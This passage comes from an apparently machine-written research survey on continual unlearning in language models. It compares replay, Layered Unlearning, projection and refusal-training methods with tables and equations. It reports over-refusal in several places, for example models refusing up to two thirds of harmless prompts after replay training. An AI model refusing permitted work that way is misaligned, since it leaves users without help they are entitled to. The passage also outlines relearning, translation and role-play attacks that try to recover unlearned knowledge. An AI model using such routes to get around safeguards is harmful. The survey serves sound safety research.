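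*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) tests the method on refusals. It studies the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken the model's refusals even when the data is harmless. The paper treats this loss as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the first task and the customer's fine-tuning as the second. Its experiments therefore involve one round of ordinary fine-tuning and no successive forget requests.

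They first trained a text-only Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked similar. They then fine-tuned the model on maths problems, film reviews or programming tasks. The methods with a buffer kept a number of safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, or 250 examples for the maths problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model complied with afterwards, averaged over three test sets.

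| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

Dark experience replay, Refresh Learning and A-GEM, which all use stored examples, did best. LwF, MagMax and EWC need no old data during the new training. Refresh Learning had the lowest rates, but it cut accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%. Dark experience replay lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points on each task.

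A-GEM uses the stored examples to compute $g_{\text{old}}$ rather than training on them. If the new gradient opposes $g_{\text{old}}$, A-GEM removes the opposing component. In the numerical example above, it would raise the −0.6 to zero without strengthening the old refusals. This was enough when the customer's data was harmless. When a tenth of the data was harmful requests with compliant answers, the model trained with A-GEM complied with 7% to 17% of harmful prompts, compared with 2% to 6% with dark experience replay.

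Alssum and colleagues conclude that dark experience replay is the most reliable of the methods across three model families, though they tested two of the families only on maths. The method reduced harmful compliance from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. Another method, Lisa, reached 0.6% on Gemma-2B, but that model solved only 21.0% of the maths problems, compared with 32.6% for dark experience replay. The buffer could be small, as cutting it from 250 examples to 50 raised harmful compliance on the Llama model only from 2.3% to 3.5% when a tenth of the data was harmful.

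Replay made the models more cautious. With the same share of harmful data, the Llama model refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts after dark experience replay, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

It's unclear how far these results apply to sequential unlearning. Training on maths problems teaches the model to answer, which may weaken its refusals, whereas refusal training for a new forget request teaches it to refuse. In the tests on vision-language models described above, models given refusal training still tended to refuse often, but many of their refusals gave the wrong reason or were responses to harmless questions. Replay would have to correct both faults, and Alssum and colleagues did not measure whether refusals gave the right reason.

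### What replay does over several tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, studied a longer sequence, although they too used ordinary fine-tuning. They trained two text-only models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in turn on programming, German-language summaries and science questions. For each task, they mixed the 5,000 new examples with a buffer of 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They tested training on the stored replies and matching the original model's scores, separately and together.

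The table shows percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. "Complied" is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gave a harmful answer. "Over-refused" is the share of harmless prompts, chosen because they look harmful, that the model refused.

| | Mistral: complied | Mistral: over-refused | Llama: complied | Llama: over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
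| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Stored replies | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Stored scores | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on the stored replies almost eliminated harmful compliance, but the Mistral model then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. The Llama model already refused most of those prompts before this training, so its increase shows more clearly on XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts, where its refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Refusals increased even though 30% of the buffer showed the model answering harmless prompts, so a retain term in the replay loss does not always prevent over-refusal.

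Balancing harmful and harmless prompts in the buffer can reduce over-refusal but increase harmful compliance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave Mistral a buffer with equal numbers of each in two of the task orders, while using both kinds of replay. Over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. Harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively.

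Matching the stored scores kept each model close to its starting point. This was a poor result for Mistral, which had complied with half of the harmful prompts before any fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues got much lower compliance rates from the same kind of penalty, probably because their stored scores came from a model that had just had safety training. In sequential unlearning, matching scores would likewise preserve whatever the model did when the developer recorded them, whether that was a good refusal, a vague one or one that gave the wrong reason.

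None of this showed in the models' performance on the new tasks. Mistral's code scores, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without replay.

The researchers also tested whether the refusals depended on a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that earlier work had linked to refusal. Removing that direction from the Llama model eliminated 71% of its refusals after training with stored scores but only 6% after training with stored replies. Training on stored replies may therefore have built a new way of refusing instead of preserving the old one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that another direction or layer might account for the difference. They also relied on automated judges throughout and did not have humans check the errors.

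### Layered Unlearning

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) also reuse old forget data, but they do so to stop an attacker from retraining a model on part of the forgotten material to recover the rest. They suspect that standard unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set. If so, relearning one part would disable the mechanism and restore the rest.

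Layered Unlearning divides the forget set into groups, or folds. With three folds, the first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The second stage unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three. In general, stage $i$ of $k$ produces the model

$$\theta_i=U\left(\theta_{i-1},\;F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i,\;R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\right),$$

where $U$ is any unlearning method, the second argument is the material to forget and the third is the material to keep, including the ordinary retain set $R$. Every stage repeats the removal of the earlier folds, much as replay repeats earlier refusals. Keeping the later folds forces the model to tell A apart from B and C, which should give A a suppression mechanism of its own.

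Qian and colleagues first tried Layered Unlearning on a small classifier of points in a plane. After standard unlearning, retraining on B restored accuracy on A from almost nothing to 0.93, but after Layered Unlearning it restored accuracy only to 0.30. They then tested Zephyr-7B, a text-only language model, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, academic subjects and the dates of world events. For unlearning, they used RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representations, and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. Neither method trains the model to refuse.

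On the questions about dangerous knowledge, retraining an RMU model on fold C raised its accuracy on fold A to 0.43 without layers but only 0.26 with them, which is about the level of guessing among four options. Layers did not protect RMU in the other direction, as retraining on A raised accuracy on C to 0.50 with layers and 0.45 without. Layers gave SimNPO some protection in both directions.

Retraining on ordinary text about the subject was a stronger attack on RMU than retraining on multiple-choice questions. After retraining on text from fold C, accuracy on A rose to 0.36 with the layers and 0.50 without them. The layers still helped, but they no longer kept accuracy close to guessing.

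With RMU, the earliest fold was the best protected, as a developer worried about old forget requests would want. The distinct mechanisms may not be the only reason, though, because the model went through unlearning on A three times and on C only once. A developer also can't run the full method on requests as they arrive, because the first stage needs the material from later requests so that the model can retain it, but could still repeat the earlier removals at each new request. Qian and colleagues warn that the method takes more computation and careful tuning at every stage, and that the model must learn to distinguish every pair of folds, which would mean 120 pairs for sixteen folds.

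### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same sequence of forget requests on a language model with and without replayed refusals, so we have no measurement of how much replay reduces refusal forgetting or how well it preserves the reasons that refusals give. The experiment would not be difficult to add to existing tests. Jin and colleagues compare seven methods on their 16 tasks, but they don't include plain replay of refusals. Their own method, CORE, rehearses using stored summaries of earlier image and text features.

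*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) uses a similar setup for an image classifier. The classifier forgets two categories in each of four rounds, and an additional loss covers the categories from earlier rounds. The evaluation also retests those earlier categories. However, a classifier only picks a label, so it has no refusals to rehearse.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on which examples to store. In *Replay What Matters*, they replayed examples while a language model learnt to carry out a single unlearning request. They built on RULE, which first trains the model on refusals and then uses reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model generates replies and earns rewards for refusing questions about the target and for answering questions about similar subjects.

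Pang and colleagues noticed that the model soon handled most of the questions correctly but kept failing on those near the boundary between the two kinds. They therefore stored groups of replies with low average rewards and trained the model on them again later.

In a test on the Harry Potter books, this raised RULE's score for retained knowledge from 46.3 to 56.2. It added 5% to 11% to training time across three benchmarks. When the researchers filled the buffer at random, performance fell to roughly the level of RULE alone. The gains were small on *TOFU*, where the task was easier.

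A buffer for sequential unlearning might likewise work better if it stored difficult questions from both sides of the boundary rather than a random selection of old refusals. The boundary questions that the model should answer might also limit the over-refusal that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado observed. Nobody has tested this over a sequence of forget requests.

### Keeping what someone asked to have deleted

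Replay creates a privacy problem. If Alice asks a developer to remove her data from a model, the developer has to keep a file of questions about her to rehearse the refusals. The file could leak, or an employee could misuse it. Alice might reasonably feel that the developer has not deleted her data.

A buffer that contains the original answers can also undo the deletion. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) combined replay with existing unlearning methods and found that a model partly relearnt a task it had unlearned because the buffer contained examples of that task. Its experiments remove a task's data from the buffer when the model unlearns the task. This protects the deletion but leaves no examples of the task to rehearse.

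The conflict is much weaker for dangerous knowledge. Both Alssum et al. and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their harmful prompts from a public dataset, and no individual had asked for those prompts to be deleted. A developer can store a question about making a weapon, paired with a refusal, and leave out the instructions. Replay is harder to defend when a private person or copyright holder has requested the removal.

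One way to keep less private data is to store questions with refusals and discard the true answers, which refusal training doesn't need. The refusals can be generic. *CURaTE*, for example, uses 229 stock refusals written by GPT-4o, both for its own method and as training targets for PO and O³. But the question may itself contain the private fact, as in "Why did Alice leave the clinic in May?" Generic refusals also don't train the model to give a reason that fits the request. Storing more specific refusals makes the buffer reveal more about what each person wanted removed.

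Another risk is that the output scores stored in dark experience replay might preserve traces of a deleted fact. These scores cover every possible continuation of the text, including the beginning of the true answer, and Yoon and colleagues found that unlearned models retained more of an author's name than their replies suggested. A developer who keeps only text would avoid this risk but have a less precise record.

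Synthetic examples would let the developer delete the original forget set and rehearse refusals on newly written questions. This could work well for copyrighted books, because a question about a novel need not reproduce any of its text. It helps less with personal data, because a synthetic question about a real person still has to identify them. Training on questions about invented people instead might teach the model to refuse questions about people in general.

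Feature averages, which summarise many examples in a single list of numbers, are harder to read than questions or photographs. How much they reveal depends on what the developer averages. An average over many pictures of tanks reveals little about any one picture, but an average over photographs of one person still describes that person. In CORE, the model uses the stored summaries to rehearse only how to recognise forgotten concepts, so they don't directly replace practice in wording refusals.

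Like replay, systems that check prompts without changing the model may keep a record of requests, stored as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a request's meaning) or refusal rules. *ICCU* assumes that developers collect requests and process them in periodic rounds, so they would hold the material for a time under any method. Replay requires them to keep it for as long as the model needs further training on it.

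Companies that send marketing face a similar problem. To stop writing to someone who has opted out, they keep the person's address on a suppression list. The list needs only enough information to recognise the person, whereas a replay buffer needs questions about them, which developers use to retrain the model. It is unclear whether data-protection authorities would accept a buffer on the same grounds.

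## Limiting how each update changes the shared weights

Replay lets a new request disturb earlier refusals and then trains them back in. Other researchers try to prevent the disturbance, arguing that one large model can handle many requests if each update avoids changing whatever the earlier removals depend on. Developers would then not have to keep questions about people who had asked for deletion, and the finished model would need no extra component to screen prompts. The methods differ in whether they hold fixed a set of directions, individual weights, whole layers or channels within a layer. The tests below all used text-only questions, and most measured whether the true answer had disappeared, not whether the model refused.

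### Removing the part of an update that interferes

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, start from the same first-order approximation as before: if $g$ is the gradient of an earlier request's loss and a new update changes the parameters by $d$, the earlier loss changes by about $g\cdot d$. To make this zero, the developer subtracts the part of $d$ that lies along $g$:

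$$d'=d-\frac{g\cdot d}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

If $g=(1,0)$ and $d=(-0.6,\,0.8)$, their dot product is −0.6, so the update would lower the earlier loss by about 0.6. Subtracting $-0.6\,g$ leaves $d'=(0,\,0.8)$, which has no first-order effect on the earlier loss. If $d$ was the direction of steepest descent for the new request's loss, with a gradient of $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, the corrected step lowers that loss by about 0.64 instead of 1.

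A-GEM, the replay method that removes only opposing components, would have left this update unchanged because it lowers the earlier loss. Belieni and colleagues remove it anyway. They treat the level of forgetting reached for a finished request as final, and argue that pushing it further reduces general ability. With refusal training, a lower loss on old requests means firmer refusals, which are not necessarily better. On MLUBench, the ungated PO model's refusals also became firmer, while it answered fewer of the questions it should have answered. The projection also applies to updates from the retain set, since those could restore a forgotten answer.

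The approximation treats the earlier loss as linear. Suppose the loss is $L(a,b)=a+\tfrac12 b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two parameters and both start at zero. The gradient at the start is $(1,0)$, as before, so the approximation predicts that a move of $(0,\,0.8)$ won't change the loss, but it raises the loss by 0.32. Splitting the move into smaller steps doesn't help if the developer keeps using the original $g$, because the model still ends up at the same point. Recomputing $g$ would require the earlier forget set, which the developer may have deleted.

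Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which Belieni and colleagues propose, avoids part of this problem by storing directions from each layer's inputs instead of gradients. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ changes the layer's output by $\Delta W x$, so the output for an old question stays the same whenever $\Delta W x=0$. For example, if a layer has one output and two weights, and its input for an old question is $(1,0)$, the output depends only on the first weight. An update of $(0,\,0.8)$ changes only the second weight, so it leaves the output unchanged, as would a step of any size in the same direction.

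After each request, COP runs the forget set through the model, records the inputs to every layer and compresses them into a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $V$. For the next request, it replaces each layer's gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^{\top}).$$

The developer stores the directions and can delete the questions, which largely answers the privacy objection to replay.

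Belieni and colleagues prove that a protected question gets exactly the same output after any number of later requests if three conditions hold. Every trainable parameter must be a weight in a linear layer, the projection must apply to the final step that changes the weights, and the stored directions must contain all of the question's layer inputs. Their experiments relax all three conditions. Some parameters outside the linear layers train freely, the optimiser alters the step after the projection, and the compression discards part of the inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover a paraphrase of an old question, because it produces different inputs. The resulting errors can accumulate, and the projection cannot correct them.

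The number of free directions in each layer is also limited. The main experiments stored up to 256 directions per layer for each request, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left after eight requests, but the experiments stopped at five.

In the first of them, Belieni and colleagues had two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, unlearn ten of *TOFU*'s invented authors, two at a time. They added COP to four methods, including IDK, which trains the model to refuse. "Overlap" in the table is the share of the true answer's wording that the model reproduces, measured on questions about all the authors it was meant to have forgotten so far.

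| | Utility after request 1 | Utility after request 5 | Overlap after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, IDK | 0.562 | 0.037 | 0.02 |
| 1B model, IDK with COP | 0.499 | 0.465 | 0.10 |
| 3B model, IDK | 0.634 | 0.056 | 0.03 |
| 3B model, IDK with COP | 0.635 | 0.477 | 0.04 |

Refusal training alone removed the answers the models were meant to forget, but also almost all the useful ones. With COP, the models kept most of their usefulness and revealed only slightly more of what they were meant to forget. The collapse without COP looks like the spread of refusals seen on MLUBench, but Belieni and colleagues measured whether answers were missing, not whether the models refused, so the models may have given wrong answers as well as refusing. The forget scores pool all requests, so the loss of a single early refusal could go unnoticed.

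The benefit for refusal training was much smaller on RWKU, a benchmark about real people the model had learnt about in its original training. After five requests covering 20 people, utility was 0.569 with COP and 0.559 without it, although the gap had been wider in the middle of the sequence. SimNPO gained more from COP, finishing at 0.720 with it and 0.620 without it. Each setting was run only once.

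### Moving forgotten and retained material apart

The algebra behind COP suggests another way to reduce interference. For one example, a layer's gradient is the product $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The overlap between the gradients of two examples is therefore

$$\langle G_1,G_2\rangle=(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)\,(x_1\cdot x_2).$$

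If the layer represents the two examples in unrelated directions, $x_1\cdot x_2$ is close to zero and training on one barely affects the other.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, train the model to separate its representations in roughly this way. Their method, CLReg, makes two versions of each forget example by paraphrasing it and by randomly dropping some numbers in its representation. An additional loss is lower when the two versions resemble each other more than the first resembles examples from the retain set. The developer adds this loss to an existing method such as NPO.

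Tang and Khanna report that CLReg sharply reduced how much usefulness the model lost over successive requests. On the news articles in *MUSE*, adding it to SimNPO cut their measure of the overlap between forgotten and retained representations from 92.2 to 11.1. However, the training term it adds only separates forgotten material from retained material, and nothing in it protects the result of one forget request from the next. CLReg also doesn't teach the model to refuse, and the benchmarks measure missing answers rather than refusals.

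### Choosing which weights to change

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confines changes to particular weights. The paper distinguishes two ways a sequence of unlearning requests harms a model. The damage from successive requests adds up. An early request can also partly erase material that a later one covers, so unlearning that material at full strength goes too far.

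They found signs of this overshooting when a model unlearned five groups of *TOFU* authors with NPO and retain training. The probability of the answers in later groups had dropped substantially before the model began unlearning those groups. At a similar level of forgetting, the model lost more utility on each group than a model that started from the original weights every time.

Their method, ALKN, begins by doing the opposite of unlearning. It trains a copy of the current model on the forget set, so that the copy knows the material better, and then moves the current model the other way:

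$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{copy}}-\theta_{t-1}).$$

If a weight of 0.50 rises to 0.56 in the copy and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the weight in the new model is 0.452. Three additions control how much the copy's weights can change.

ALKN first reduces the training on anything that the model has already partly forgotten. It multiplies the loss on each word fragment by

$$\tilde y=\sigma\big(s\,(p-1)\big),$$

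where $p$ is the probability the model gave that fragment before the request, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $s$ is a constant. With $s=10$, the value that Belieni and colleagues used when they tested ALKN, a fragment with probability 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.27 and one with probability 0.5 gets 0.007. Half-forgotten material therefore has almost no influence on the copy.

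ALKN also keeps a running score for every weight. The score is meant to rise when a change to the weight would serve both the forget request and the retain set, and it falls if an earlier request has already used the weight. Only weights with scores above a threshold can change, and the threshold rises during training, so fewer weights can change as training continues. If a weight that an earlier request used can still change, ALKN trains it at a lower learning rate.

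Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested ALKN on Phi-1.5, a small text-only model. After the model unlearned five groups of four authors, its utility had fallen from 0.524 to 0.453 with ALKN, to 0.184 with NPO and retain training, and to 0.081 with gradient ascent and retain training. The researchers describe ALKN's loss as less than 0.06, which is correct only if the loss from the first group is excluded. They measured overlap with the true answers, the probability of those answers and similarity to a retrained model, which show whether the answers are missing but not whether the model refuses.

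Belieni and colleagues had less success with ALKN. When they ran it on five smaller *TOFU* requests, utility on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.534 after the first request to 0.004 after the last. Different models and settings may explain some of the disagreement, and both teams were comparing ALKN with their own or rival methods.

Belieni and colleagues also object to the idea of using separate weights for each request, because the requests can still affect each other. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. The first request suppresses an answer by cutting $w_1$ from 1 to 0.1. The second request changes only $w_2$, raising it from 1 to 5. The signal for the suppressed answer then grows fivefold, even though the two requests changed different weights.

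### Three hundred requests

*FIT to Forget* combines a restriction on layers with choices about the data and the training method. Its procedure, FIT, first filters each request, because repeatedly unlearning similar text can suppress ordinary words that the texts share. FIT splits the new request into chunks, compares each with earlier forget requests, and keeps any chunk that resembles none of them. If a chunk resembles earlier material, FIT measures how much the loss on the whole request changes without it, and drops the chunk only if the change is small. This second check is meant for cases such as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but concern different people. The filter needs a record of past requests, so FIT shares part of replay's storage problem.

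Next, FIT estimates how strongly the model relies on the material by measuring how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input's embedding. It uses this score to choose one of six standard unlearning methods. Low scores lead to aggressive methods such as training on random labels, medium scores to moderate ones such as NPO, and high scores to cautious ones such as NPO with a penalty for drifting on the retain set. FIT is more cautious at high scores because removing the most influential material can do the most damage elsewhere.

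FIT then switches off each layer in turn and records how much the loss on the request changes. It updates only the quarter of layers that affect the loss most, which would be eight layers in a 32-layer model. It repeats this selection for every request.

The main test used 300 requests from the synthetic PCH benchmark. PCH has 600 examples in total, including the retain set, so a request can have contained fewer than two examples on average. The researchers compared each model with a reference model that had trained only on the retain examples. With $F$ for the unlearned model's combined score on the forget set and $F_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, they defined

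$$\text{Forget Degree}=\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}}-1\right|\right).$$

Retain Utility applies the same formula to the retain set. The formula penalises forgetting too much and forgetting too little equally, so if $F_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.4, models with $F=0.2$ and $F=0.6$ both score 0.5.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The reference model scored 58.8% on it. The researchers did not run O³, an adapter-based method, on GSM8K.

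| Method | Forget Degree, 60 requests | Retain Utility, 60 requests | Forget Degree, 300 requests | Retain Utility, 300 requests | GSM8K, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 50.8 |
| NPO with penalty | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 53.0 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 57.1 |
| O³ | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.63 | – |
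| FIT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57.0 |

FIT overtook ALKN and O³ only late in the sequence. Both still scored higher than FIT after 120 requests, but their scores kept falling while FIT's levelled off. On the larger Qwen3-14B, FIT ended at 0.89 for forgetting and 0.78 for retention, close to O³'s 0.86 and 0.75. ALKN held up much better in this test than in Belieni and colleagues' test, even over 300 requests.

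Restricting the layers accounted for only part of FIT's success. Without this restriction, the final Llama scores fell to 0.40 and 0.48. Using one fixed unlearning method for every request lowered them further, to 0.14 and 0.07, and reduced accuracy on the maths problems to 14.1%. Removing the filter had the smallest effect, with scores of 0.66 and 0.63.

These results provide little evidence about refusals, and the metric would penalise them. If a model refused every forget question, its responses would overlap with the true answers less than those of the reference model, which guesses, so its Forget Degree would fall. None of the six unlearning methods that FIT chooses from teaches a model to refuse. The table is evidence that a model can still do maths after hundreds of small deletions, and any method of preserving refusals would also need to preserve that ability.

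### Tracking risk across requests

ALKN records which weights earlier requests used, but not whether those weights remain relevant. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, argue that they may lose relevance because other parts of the network may take over when unlearning suppresses one route to an answer. Their method, TFR-Net, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a value between 0 and 1 that controls the strength of each of many channels (individual outputs of selected layers). Lowering the value weakens the channel for every input.

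For each request, TFR-Net estimates how much a channel matters to the forget examples and to the retain set. The difference between the two gives the channel's current risk $\chi_t$. Channels that matter only briefly are poor targets, so the method keeps a running average of the risk:

$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\chi_t.$$

It also records how often a channel's risk has been high ($\omega_t$), how fast the average is changing ($\nu_t$), how abruptly that rate is changing ($\xi_t$) and how widely the risk varies ($\sigma_t$). These determine the channel's priority for suppression:

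$$\Gamma_t=\frac{\mu_t\,(1+\lambda_\omega\,\omega_t)}{1+|\nu_t|+|\xi_t|+\sigma_t}.$$

Suppose that one channel has a risk of 0.6 in each of three requests, while another has risks of 0, 0 and 1.2. Assume also that every running average gives equal weight to the past and the present, all records start at zero, $\lambda_\omega$ is 1 and a risk of 0.6 counts as high. The first channel then has a priority of 0.76 and the second 0.34, so TFR-Net turns down the first, even though the second looks twice as risky in the third request.

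Repeated suppression leaves fewer usable channels, so TFR-Net also reopens some. A channel qualifies if its dial is nearly at zero, its present and past risks are low, and reopening it would improve performance on the retain set. TFR-Net restores half of what the channel has lost. If the loss on the retain set has then risen too far, it returns all the dials and records to their state before the request. This rollback protects the model's users but leaves the new request unfulfilled.

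Wu and colleagues tested TFR-Net on LLaMA-7B with 20 unlearning requests of eight questions each, in separate runs on arithmetic, science and yes-or-no questions. After all 20 requests, accuracy on the forget set was 0% for arithmetic, 27% for science and 55% for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. On their combined measure of forgetting and retention, TFR-Net averaged 59.4, compared with 51.0 for the best of six other methods.

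The evidence for tracking history is weaker. Removing the check on past risk raised final accuracy on the forget sets by only two to four percentage points, on samples of 100 questions. Wu and colleagues also show that the most relevant channels changed greatly during the sequence, but they measured relevance on a new set of forget questions each time, and new questions might use different channels even if no old knowledge had moved. On *TOFU*, the method hardly changed the model, reducing one measure of privacy leakage from 28.1 to 27.3.

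Like FIT's scores, TFR-Net's measure wrong or missing answers. TFR-Net cannot teach a model to refuse, because it only weakens parts of an otherwise unchanged model.

### Training towards one fixed refusal

JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, does teach a refusal. It places no restriction on which weights can change and instead uses a loss that starts gently. The forget loss compares the model's predictions with the fixed reply "No idea", repeated or cut to the length of the original answer. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

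$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more common measure. With a forget set $D_f$, a retain set $D_r$ and the original model $\pi_0$, the full loss is

$$\begin{aligned}L=&\;\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\sum_t \text{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^{\text{ref}}_{<t}),\;y^{\text{ref}}_t\big)\\&+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\sum_t \text{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\end{aligned}$$

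where $y^{\text{ref}}$ is the refusal and $y^{\text{ref}}_t$ stands for a distribution with all its probability on the refusal's next fragment. The second line asks the model to keep its original predictions on retain questions, whether or not they were correct.

The benefit lies in the size of the first updates. If the model gives the next fragment of the refusal probability $q$, ordinary refusal training pushes on the model's output scores with a strength of $2(1-q)$. For JensUn, Singh and colleagues derive

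$$q\,(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

At $q=0.001$, the push from ordinary refusal training is almost 2, while JensUn's is 0.007. At $q=0.5$, they are 1 and 0.27. The retain term exerts no push at first, because the model has not yet changed. Ordinary refusal training can therefore move the model a long way before the retain term starts to counteract it. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the model never recovered the quality it lost in this early phase.

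*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested JensUn on a sequence of unlearning requests and found that the model often began its reply with part of the refusal and then continued with nonsense. The paper's successor method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse with a full sentence that the original model already tends to produce when asked about a fact that doesn't exist. For Llama, this is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information". Half of the weight in the loss is on the first fragment of the sentence, since a reply that starts badly rarely recovers.

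JensUn++ also trains on some examples that begin with part of the true answer and then switch to the refusal, so that the model learns to stop even after it has started to reveal the answer. To keep either forgetting or retaining from dominating training, the method multiplies the forget loss by the ratio of the retain gradient's length to the forget gradient's length. If these lengths are 0.1 and 2, it multiplies the forget loss by about 0.05. It also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same form, so that the model cannot learn when to refuse from phrasing alone.

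The test used SUITE, a benchmark that Peleg and colleagues built around four topics with 25 facts each. The model unlearned the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, in that order. SUITE tests each fact directly, in reverse and through indirect clues, with 15 wordings of every question. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers reveal it. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.2-3B after all four topics. "Nearest questions" are about the same person or thing but fall outside the forget request, such as what year the Challenger shuttle first flew.

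| Method | Facts still known | Gibberish on forget questions | Accuracy, all retain questions | Accuracy, nearest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 |

The 3% for JensUn++ is an average over the four topics. No facts came back from the first three, but three of the 25 facts (12%) in the final topic remained. This is the reverse of refusal forgetting, which weakens earlier requests, because only the newest request was weak here. French and Spanish translations, role-play and other attempts to get round the refusal did not raise the average. A second model, Ministral-3-3B, also averaged 3% and did not produce gibberish either.

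This comes closer than any other study in this section to measuring lasting refusals, but it does not measure a refusal rate. A language model judged whether each reply contained the fact, and a separate score recorded gibberish, so a fluent wrong answer would pass both checks. The design also cannot detect irrelevant refusals, because the tested model gives the same reason for every topic.

That shared refusal may explain much of the result. The gradients from training on the Salem trials and on the Challenger disaster probably point in similar directions, because in both cases the model learns to begin with "Unfortunately". Each new topic would then strengthen the old refusals instead of weakening them, as happened with PO on MLUBench. It is unclear whether the gentle start also helps old refusals last, because the test did not vary the loss alone.

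If later topics reinforce a common refusal, that refusal should also spread to neighbouring questions, and to some extent it did. Accuracy on the nearest questions fell by 5.3 percentage points on Llama and 9.4 on Ministral, much more than on the retain set as a whole. Peleg and colleagues report accuracy here rather than refusals, but over-refusal is the most likely cause because JensUn++ produces so little gibberish.

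The choice of retain questions mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained JensUn++ to forget only the Challenger disaster, using a simpler dataset without closely related retain questions, accuracy on the nearest questions fell from 44% to zero. The same method with the same loss had made the model refuse, or otherwise fail to answer, every question about the shuttle itself that it could previously answer. A developer who wants precise refusals therefore has to write, for every unlearning request, both questions the model should refuse and closely related ones it should still answer, however carefully the updates are limited.

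It is unclear whether JensUn++ achieved its result without replay. Its loss contains no term for earlier requests, and every SUITE topic has its own forget and retain questions. But the main text of the paper does not state whether training on later topics included forget questions from earlier ones. If it did, replay would partly explain why the three topics stayed forgotten.

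## A separate adapter for each request, with a gate

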